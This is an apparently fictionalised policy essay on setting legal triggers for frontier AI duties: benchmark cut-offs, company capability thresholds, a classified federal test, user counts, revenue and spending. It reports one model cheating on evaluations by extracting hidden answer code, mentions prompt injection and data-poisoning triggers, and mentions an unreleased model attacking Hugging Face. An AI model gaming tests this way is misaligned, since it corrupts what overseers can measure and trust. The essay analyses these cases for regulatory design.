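Suppose a law applied to models that score at least 80 per cent. It would cover Astra based on any result in the right-hand column, but not based on any result in the middle column. A cut-off of 50 per cent would not solve the problem, because with the Standard harness, whether the law covered Astra would then depend on the effort setting. The same organisation obtained all 12 results honestly by testing the same model.

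ARC Prize reports scores from both harnesses because the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A law about danger should probably use the higher score, since customers and attackers will use whatever software works best. But then the developer would supply part of the software used to test its own model, and a company with worse software would get a lower score for an equally capable model.

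OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's release. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two memory settings for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI wanted a higher score because it was advertising a product. If a legal duty applied above a certain score, OpenAI would instead have a reason to defend the harness it criticised.

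Press reports also compared scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. A legislator who picked a cut-off from the news coverage could easily have combined numbers from two different tests.

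**Time horizons.** METR measures how long a software task a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. It fits a curve that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

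When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Suppose a model honestly solves three of the ten longest tasks, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent if the evaluators discard the five tasks. METR's real estimates differed far more than these. The last column of the table applies an imaginary cut-off of 24 hours.

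| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Both intervals include 24 hours, so whoever lost under one of these methods could plausibly argue that the true value was on the other side of 24 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

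A statute could require that cheating always count as failure. By that measure, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, and below Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. But extracting hidden code is close to hacking, so this rule could lower a model's score for showing the skill that a cybersecurity law is meant to address. METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend when it concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That was sensible, but it required the kind of expert judgement that a numerical cut-off in law is supposed to make unnecessary.

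**Faulty questions.** SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, with automatic tests that check each solution. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. If the tests for those 82 or more problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 per cent. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. A law with a cut-off of 85 per cent could then exempt a flawless model and cover a weaker one that had memorised answers.

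Such errors don't justify abandoning testing, because a regulator can specify the harness, the effort setting and the treatment of cheating, just as the European Commission specifies which operations count towards training compute. But two people who apply the same compute rules to the same training records should get nearly the same total, whereas the people who write test rules have to anticipate new behaviour, such as Sol's exploits.

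### How quickly a fixed score ages

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98 per cent and calls the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores have no room left to rise. A legislator who chose a cut-off of 50 per cent in July 2025 might have expected it to identify only extraordinary models for years.

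The two figures come from slightly different tests. The original set had 50 problems. After finding errors in many FrontierMath problems, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 in June 2026. This difference can explain only a small part of the rise.

If the odds of solving a problem had grown at a constant rate over those 14 months, the best score would have passed 10 per cent after about seven weeks and 90 per cent a little over nine months later. Real progress is less regular, so this is only a rough estimate of how long the benchmark could usefully separate leading models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect just over a year after the governor signed it. If the law had used a score on this benchmark, a score that was impressive at signing could have become unremarkable before anyone had to comply.

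Whether this is a fault depends on what the cut-off stands for. If lawmakers use a mathematics score to find the frontier, an old cut-off will cover more and more ordinary models. If a score marks the point where a model can help someone build a weapon, every model above it may be dangerous, and the law should cover them all, however many there are. A test of one dangerous capability can therefore age better than a general score, provided that its tasks stay secret and some of them are hard enough. Keeping tasks hard enough may be difficult in cybersecurity, where OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on the ExploitBench benchmark. Once a model gets a perfect score, the test can't measure how much further it could go.

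### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of the resulting policies. The capability thresholds in these policies mostly describe in words what a model can do, and a law could refer to them or copy them.

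OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two ways for a model to reach its Critical level in cybersecurity. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify a test score or a number of systems. An internal safety group reviews test results and other evidence, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

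This process produced an inconclusive result in August 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI tightened its internal controls, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level.

A company that says it "cannot rule out" a capability is describing its evidence. Suppose evaluators estimate a 20 per cent chance that a model has reached the Critical level. A duty that applies only when a model has probably reached that level would not cover this model, but a duty that applies when the chance is above 5 per cent would. The lower threshold is worth considering when the harm would be very large.

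The choice also affects the developer's incentive to test. If the regulator has to show that a model has reached a level, the developer benefits from testing as little as possible, because the model stays exempt when evidence is missing. If the duty applies until the developer can rule the level out, the developer has a reason to pay for good tests.

But nobody can completely rule out a capability, so a law that used the phrase without defining it might cover every large model. Lawmakers would need to define it, for instance by requiring that the model fail a set of tests run by an independent team with full access, good tools and a fixed amount of time. This would still be imperfect, but a developer could at least find out how to become exempt.

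Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers models that could help more capable groups produce novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards, but judged it to be below CB-2.

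The two findings are compatible, since substantial help with known weapons doesn't amount to help with novel ones. But another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same test results, because terms such as "significantly" and "novel" are open to interpretation. Anthropic publishes its conclusion and part of its evidence in the system card, but it would also bear the burden of a stricter conclusion.

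Companies also revise their thresholds. Future of Life Institute (2025) assessed an earlier Anthropic policy, whose levels had different names, and noted that the company was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. Anthropic shared its current list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations, such as government safety institutes. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the company's "critical capability levels", and the company added a new kind of level in April 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses another set of risk tiers, which cover manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons.

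If a statute adopted each developer's own thresholds, two companies with equally dangerous models could have different duties, and either could change its duties by editing a document. California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem. It requires a developer to explain its own thresholds in a safety framework, but those thresholds affect only what the developer does to comply, not whether the law covers it.

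### Does passing a test mean that someone could do harm?

Even a well-run evaluation measures performance on a test, while lawmakers are concerned with what people could do with the model, and in biology the difference can be large. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) asked difficult questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 per cent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas. The test did not measure whether a beginner using o3 would do well in a laboratory, though someone who saw only these scores might expect so.

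Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use leading AI models, and the other had only ordinary internet sources. Both groups attempted tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

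Only four people in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6 per cent), so the trial provides no evidence that AI helped beginners finish. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without AI, but even this difference was not quite statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

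The result is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but the trial was too small to rule out an important effect on completing the whole sequence. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 per cent at the usual significance level. The trial also doesn't show what the models could do for trained biologists, who are closer to the groups that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is meant to address.

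A trial like this also couldn't serve as the trigger itself, because recruiting beginners, teaching them to work safely and waiting for cells to grow takes months. The models in this trial were already well behind the frontier when the results came out. No comparable result exists for models released in 2026, so regulators don't know whether their much higher scores come with greater success in the lab.

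Regulators could use trials to calibrate cheaper tests. If they repeated the experiment regularly with models at several levels of ability, they could find the score at which beginners started to succeed more often and move the cut-off there. Pogge similarly used nutrition data to check an income line. Until someone has calibrated a biology test this way, a high score on it is a good reason to require further study and stronger security, but it is weak evidence that the model would let an untrained person make a weapon.

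### The federal test that nobody outside can see

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells US agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold is for a voluntary programme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

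Developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order creates no duty to do so and expressly rules out a mandatory licence. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the process to operate more like a classified intelligence function than public rulemaking.

The White House finished the framework for this programme in August but did not publish it. It was still unreleased in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Public knowledge of it comes mainly from people who attended briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.

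"Closed-source" here means that the developer does not release the model's files for others to run. This condition is unrelated to capability, since an open model could be equally good at breaking into computers. Its developer also could not withdraw it after release. As Nolan points out, the framework leaves out the open Chinese models that worry Washington most. The framework also encourages companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so it would do little about a model that escapes during earlier internal testing.

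There is a good security reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A list of the attacks the NSA tries would show foreign governments which weaknesses it considers important and which it may have overlooked. Developers could also train their models on the test questions, and the results would soon mean little. A precise threshold might reveal something about what American agencies can do or defend against. Anthropic presumably had similar reasons for sharing its list of worrying biological capabilities so narrowly.

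This argument is much weaker for the framework as a whole. The order keeps the benchmarking process classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too, but the order does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but that statement doesn't identify any harm from publication.

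Critics with different political views objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that favours stricter rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that few open-source developers were among those who saw the framework. Large companies can therefore prepare for a review, while smaller competitors have to guess whether it applies to them. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

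A voluntary programme can have serious effects on a company. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6 and a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's leading models under an export-control order. Both happened while officials were still developing the framework. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should remain classified, but wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that qualify a model as covered, the standard of evidence and the decision process. A developer should also receive written reasons and be able to appeal to another authority, because it can't contest a decision it doesn't understand.

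De Mooy cites US export control as a precedent. For decades, the government published limits such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. This supports the principle of publishing a threshold without the assessment method, but it is a weaker precedent for measuring AI capabilities. An engineer can read a key's length from a product's design, whereas a developer who knows the threshold for "automated cyber-capabilities" must still test its model to find out whether the model exceeds it.

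De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict before training finishes whether the government will review their model. No capability test can guarantee that, but her suggestion of a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by classified tests, comes closer if developers can forecast what the screen measures. A developer would then know in advance that it had to submit a model, even if it didn't know every question the NSA would ask.

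Developers, like governments, can keep evaluations secret. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, so it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on Sol. METR found the review reasonable and did not change its conclusions, but warned that the public should not rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight. A law that depends on outside evaluators could give them a right to report to the regulator without the developer's consent, while protecting trade secrets and dangerous details.

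### Published hazard levels

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will have a new opportunity to pass binding rules, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, offers them an alternative to the secret threshold. The government would sort AI models into hazard levels and require safeguards for each, much as it already does for nuclear facilities and pathogen laboratories.

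The levels do not exist yet. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write them together. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and would have six months to publish them with a plan to put them into effect. Federal examiners, working inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its risk.

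Publication would address several objections to the White House framework. Developers could see what each level required, legislators could debate whether the safeguards were strict enough, and a company that disagreed with its classification could cite the text. Because the examiners would be present while a company was building a model, they could also notice a dangerous capability earlier than reviewers who receive a nearly finished product.

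The risk from an AI model is harder to measure than the hazard from a nuclear facility. The Department of Energy can sort nuclear facilities largely by how much of each radioactive material they hold, because physicists can estimate the dose people would receive if it escaped. Nobody can similarly estimate harm from a model's score on a hacking test. Laboratory biosafety levels are a closer match, because experts use judgement to assign a pathogen to a published level, considering how easily it spreads, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists.

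AI hazard levels would probably work in the same way and would have the measurement problems described above. Examiners would still have to choose a harness, decide how to handle cheating and judge whether a test result meant anything outside the test. But they would at least be independent of the developer and have full access to the model. The agencies could publish the definitions and the safeguards, keep the test questions secret, and let a second team with security clearance repeat any test whose result the developer disputed.

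Six months is not much time to set levels for three very different dangers, because little evidence connects test scores to harm even in biology, where researchers have looked hardest. Rough levels would be acceptable at first if they only determined how closely examiners looked at a model, but levels that could stop a release would need better evidence.

The proposal also leaves open which companies are developing "the most advanced AI models" and must admit examiners. Someone has to decide that before the examiners test anything, so even a law based on capability would need a simpler trigger to determine which companies to examine.

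## Weigh users, revenue and research spending as triggers

A regulator can choose which companies to examine by how many people use their models, or by how much the companies earn and spend. These figures are easier to obtain than test results. But they describe a model's customers or its maker rather than what the model can do, so they suit some harms and duties much better than others.

### Harms that grow with use

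The number of users is a reasonable proxy for the scale of some harms. Discrimination, for example, grows roughly in proportion to use. If software for screening job applicants wrongly rejects one qualified woman in 100, it will reject about 20 at an employer where 2,000 qualified women apply, and about 200,000 across a market where 20 million do. Manipulation and emotional dependence follow a similar pattern. A chatbot that steers people towards one political party could hardly affect a national election if it had 500 users, but it might if it had 50 million.

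A user threshold works best when services do about the same harm per user, which they often don't. If a companion chatbot has 300,000 teenage users and one in 50 becomes dependent on it, it harms 6,000 people. If a translation app has 50 million users and seriously misleads one in 100,000, it harms 500. A law for services with more than 45 million users would cover the translation app but not the chatbot.

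Some very large harms also grow with use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on. Attackers might trick it into revealing private information by hiding instructions in web pages, or plant material in its training data that makes it malfunction when it receives a certain signal. Such an attack could disrupt systems across the economy even if the model contained no information about weapons.

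A weapon design is different, because one conversation may be enough to obtain it. The number of users still has some bearing on the risk, since a larger public probably includes more people with bad intentions. If one user in a million would seek such a design, and users act independently, the chance that at least one of n users does so is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^n.

This comes to about 10 per cent at 100,000 users, 63 per cent at a million and 95 per cent at three million. At 45 million it is a near certainty, so a duty that began there would come far too late. A threshold of 100,000 users would cover many harmless apps, yet it would still miss a model that someone steals before release or one that escapes its developer's control during testing, because neither has any users at that point.

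### Reach measures in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10 per cent of the population. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) explains that services of this size create societal risks that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller services. The Commission has to adjust the threshold if the EU's population rises or falls 5 per cent from its 2020 level. By October 2025, the population had grown by only 2.7 million.

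The same report concludes that the threshold is well calibrated. It notes that the Commission had designated more services than expected, of many kinds, including the shopping sites Temu and Shein, which did not operate as marketplaces in the EU when the law passed. This is good evidence that a reach threshold can quickly pick up new kinds of large service, but it doesn't show that services with 20 million users are safe.

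The AI Act uses reach in a more limited way. Its Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The Commission considers this number among other criteria when it decides whether to designate a model that the compute threshold missed, so passing it does not automatically trigger the act's duties on systemic risk. *Recital 111*, part of the act's preamble, also lists the training data, the number of end users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. Weighing the figure against other evidence seems sensible, because a bank with 50,000 staff and a self-employed plumber each count as one business user.

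### How a company counts its users

The DSA's term for a user is "active recipient". For a search engine, this means someone who submits a query and sees results, according to the European Commission's non-binding guidance, *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). The person doesn't need an account. Someone who opens the search page and leaves without typing anything does not count.

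The company counts its users each month, averages the counts over six months, and publishes the average at least twice a year. Averaging smooths out a single busy month, but it also hides fast growth. A service with 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 million users in successive months has an average of 45 million, although its latest figure is 70 million.

Where they can, companies should count a person who uses both a phone and a laptop only once, but the DSA gives them no permission to track people to do this. *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA*, by ten Thije and van Hoboken, points out that if everyone is counted twice, the threshold effectively applies at about 22 million people. The paper also finds no clear rule for locating someone who hides their location with a virtual private network.

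Companies may leave bots out of their user counts if they can identify them. The guidance treats bots as inauthentic users, which made sense in 2023 but is harder to apply to an AI agent that searches for flights at a real person's request. If the company excludes the agent's queries, it may fail to count that person.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, from Search Engine Journal, reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot with this status. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. Most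 of these risks grow with use, so a trigger based on user numbers fits the duties fairly well.

The figures below are OpenAI's own. The two earliest come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Count published for the period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
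| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

ChatGPT search was thus far above the threshold by September 2025, but the Commission took another 11 months to designate it, and the duties start about four months after that. Counting users did not cause the delay, since the Commission designated Shein within two months of its reporting 108 million users in February 2024. With ChatGPT, officials first had to decide what kind of service it was, and they were still assessing it in late April 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). They eventually called it "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" (quoted in Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under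 DSA*). The next case may go faster. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* notes that the Commission looked at what the service does rather than its label, so other assistants that search the web could follow.

The published number covers only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say these are only some of its EU users, since the chatbot answers many questions without searching. If OpenAI changed the software to search more often, the count would rise even with no new users. This may explain some of the growth in the table, because the figures do not separate new users from existing ones for whom ChatGPT began to search.

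A person who confides in ChatGPT every night but never triggers a search is therefore missing from the count, although dependence on a chatbot is one of the harms that a user threshold suits best. It is also unclear whether the new duties protect that person. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that this includes the chat function. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. A new law could avoid the problem by counting everyone who exchanges messages with an AI system, however it produces its answers.

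### Users whom the developer cannot see

ChatGPT's users are relatively easy to count because OpenAI runs the website and the app. Many developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to a model and get answers back. If six companies build apps on the same model and each app has 10 million EU users, the model may reach 60 million people, but no app comes near the 45 million threshold. The model's developer has six business customers, or perhaps only one if it sells access through a cloud company.

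A law that counts users must also settle whom to count when an AI assistant is built into another product, such as a word processor. It could count everyone who opens the program or only those who ask the assistant for something. The DSA already has this difficulty with videos embedded in other companies' websites. As ten Thije and van Hoboken explain, its definition of an online interface covers "any software", which suggests that people who watch an embedded video count. But its preamble excludes incidental use through links, which may mean they don't.

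If a developer publishes its model's parameters, or weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer has no record of who does. Download counts are a poor substitute for user counts. A hosting company might download a model once and serve ten million people with it, while an automated system might download the same file a thousand times for one research team. User counts are therefore least reliable for the models that a developer cannot withdraw after release.

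A regulator could instead measure volume, such as the number of tokens a model produces. Developers and cloud companies can get this figure from billing records without identifying anybody. But a programmer who leaves 20 agents running overnight, each producing five million tokens, generates as much text as 100,000 people who each receive an answer of 1,000 tokens. Volume may be a better guide than the number of users to what agents could do unsupervised, but it is a worse guide to how many people a chatbot could manipulate. It also misses the output of copies that people run on their own machines.

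### What revenue and research spending measure

Money is easier to trace than user numbers. California, New York and Illinois apply their fullest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois counts gross revenue from the preceding calendar year, including affiliated companies' revenue, according to the National Law Review. The developer must also have trained a frontier model.

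Anthropic's June 2026 framework (Anthropic, 2026) would instead cover a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and meets one of two financial conditions. Either its yearly AI revenue is above $500 million, or its yearly spending on AI research and development is above $1 billion. The revenue figure would rise with inflation. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that an earlier Anthropic proposal used revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion of research or capital spending. The new version would therefore no longer cover a company that earns $200 million and spends $600 million on research. It also leaves out capital spending, so a developer would not reach the spending figure just by building data centres.

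| Test | Revenue | Research spending | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, fullest duties | More than $500 million, from any business | Not used | Preceding calendar year |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than $500 million, from AI | Or more than $1 billion on AI | One year, not specified further |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Not used | More than $1 billion on general-purpose AI | Last year, or planned for this year |

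Revenue mainly measures whether a company can bear the cost of a duty. If audits and reports cost $2 million a year, they take 0.4 per cent of a company's annual revenue when that revenue is $500 million, but 20 per cent when it is $10 million. This difference is a good reason to lighten the duties on small developers, but it has nothing to do with how dangerous their models are.

Revenue is also loosely connected to the ability to build frontier models. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a final training run of 10^26 operations leaves out salaries and experiments, and few companies with tiny revenues can pay for all of this without investors. But thousands of companies earn more than $500 million a year, and most of them sell groceries, insurance, airline tickets or the like. A law based only on revenue would cover them all, which is presumably why the states apply the figure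 only to companies that have trained a frontier model.

Counting only revenue from AI excludes the supermarkets, but it creates an accounting problem. A software company with ten million subscribers might add an AI assistant to its $20-a-month office package and raise the price to $24. If only the increase counts, its AI revenue is $480 million a year, just below Anthropic's cut-off. If the whole subscription counts, it is about $2.9 billion. The scope provisions in Anthropic's framework contain no rule for dividing such income.

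Research spending is closer to the activity that worries legislators, because a company has to pay for experiments and chips before it has a dangerous model to sell. But it is harder for outsiders to check, since listed American companies publish their total research spending but usually not the share that goes to AI, and private companies need not publish accounts. A regulator or auditor with access to the books could work out the figure, but would need rules for counting items such as chips used to train models at night and answer customers' questions during the day.

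### The argument for regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for an entity-based trigger, in a paper they wrote before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They propose applying safety law to the few large companies at the frontier (five to ten in the United States, by their count) and then examining everything those companies do that bears on the risk.

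They argue, in part, that a "model" is an unstable thing to regulate. A finished AI system may combine several models with other software, and its abilities depend partly on how much computation it uses while running. Dozens of small models dividing a task might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each was cheap to train. Developers also keep adjusting models after release, so a law that requires a report on every new model has to define when an old one becomes new. If the duty instead falls on the company, it can report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found, and before any decision that may greatly increase capability or risk.

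Other dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any particular model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model from the same company that has it. Checking each model separately could miss what the two can do together.

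They compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law regulates many financial institutions as a whole rather than product by product, with requirements that vary by size. Regulators approve medicines one by one because a change at the company does not usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. A chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks and has to defend against new attacks is more like the bank's product.

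Much of this supports duties that cover the whole company, which a law could impose without a trigger based on spending. For example, it could require any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to secure its training methods and vet its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law would have many of the same benefits and call it a possible intermediate step, but they object that it would keep the problems of measuring compute.

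So the case for a spending trigger depends on whether spending is the better measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to argue that the group of companies at the frontier, and their spending, change more slowly than the technology and are easier for legislators to follow. Better algorithms also affect spending less, because a company that learns to train the same model for half the price will probably put the savings into a better one. But their sample clause counts research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models that can reason across many fields about as well as people, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a particular project had that aim. That dispute could decide the case for a company that spends $1.1 billion a year on such research, though it matters little for one that spends $10 billion.

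The companies could also try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one.

### Strong models without much money, and the reverse

A company can build a strong model without the revenue that these tests require. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 before its first fundraising round, which raised $7.4 billion in 2026, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, V3's main training run cost about $5.3 million. That excludes staff and earlier experiments, so DeepSeek's total research spending was certainly much higher. A revenue test would not necessarily cover a company like this, and investors' money does not count as revenue.

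Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that an entity-based law may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They maintain that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced companies would continue to create risks of their own, such as models that deceive their developers in more sophisticated ways. They admit they have no very good answer for other developers, beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack. This concession matters because a developer that can cheaply copy last year's most dangerous capability is far below a $1 billion cut-off.

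The opposite error is to cover a rich company whose models are harmless. A carmaker might spend $1.5 billion a year on general-purpose AI for its vehicles and factories and never come close to the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would probably cover it. Anthropic's test would exclude it unless it also trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. If the only duty is to report to a regulator, the mistake would cost a company of that size little. A duty to pay for yearly evaluations of weapons-related capabilities would waste the time of scarce specialists as well as the carmaker's money.

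A test based on the previous year's revenue can take effect long after a newly funded company releases its first model. Suppose a laboratory opens in January 2028 with $5 billion from investors. That year it spends $3 billion on research, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, releases it in October, and earns $200 million. In 2029 it earns $2 billion. Under a test like Illinois's, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2030, 15 months after the release. Until then it has only the lighter duties that apply to smaller frontier developers. Illinois then gives it another 90 days to hire an auditor.

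A test based on research spending would apply much sooner. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover this laboratory from January 2028, because it includes companies that plan to spend more than $1 billion in the current year. A regulator could check the plan against board-approved budgets and chip contracts. If a company budgets $900 million and then spends $1.2 billion, the clause covers it the following January based on its actual spending.

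### Models with no outside users

Developers increasingly use their own models before anyone else can, and some never go on sale. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so its public user count was zero. Counting the developer's employees as users would not help much, since 200 engineers might direct 10,000 agents that write code, run experiments and can access the company's most sensitive systems.

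Revenue tests work better for companies with unreleased models, but only when the company also sells AI products. OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT would put it above $500 million whatever it did with an unreleased model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. If the developer did nothing else, it would have no AI customers, and its lawyers could argue that its profits came from trading, not AI. A trigger based on research spending would still apply.

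The duties have to cover a company's internal models as well as the company itself. The Illinois law requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage risks from internal use. Anthropic's framework would require a public risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model that is "substantially riskier" than those the developer offers to the public. The developer would make that comparison itself, at least at first. If it started using such a model the day after publishing a report, the public might not learn of it for six months.

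A more direct measure would be the amount of computing power a company uses to run its own models, especially for AI research. California's November proposal to make developers disclose this figure for automated AI research comes closest to this. A regulator could get the figure while the activity was going on and check it against the company's records of chip use. It would reveal a large internal deployment that user counts miss and that revenue reflects only once the company makes money from it, though it would not show whether the models were dangerous.

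## Set the cut-off by weighing the two kinds of error

After choosing a quantity, lawmakers still have to set the cut-off. Moving it mostly trades one kind of error for the other. Which error is worse depends on how large the loss could be and on what the law requires of the developers it covers.

### When a duty is worth its cost

A duty is worth imposing on a model when

p × L × s > c.

Here p is the probability that the model causes severe harm if the law imposes no duty, L is the loss from that harm, s is the share of the loss that the duty would prevent, and c is the cost of complying. The cost includes auditors, staff time, and whatever the developer and its customers lose if the duty delays a release.

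This is the earlier test, p × b > c, with the benefit b split into L and s. The split helps because people may agree on one but not the other. A legislator who expects a $10 billion disaster may still think filing a form would do almost nothing to prevent it.

Suppose that testing a model and reporting the results costs $2 million and would prevent 10 per cent of a $1 billion loss if the model were going to cause one. The duty then saves $100 million, so it pays for itself when the probability p that the model would cause the loss is above 2 per cent.

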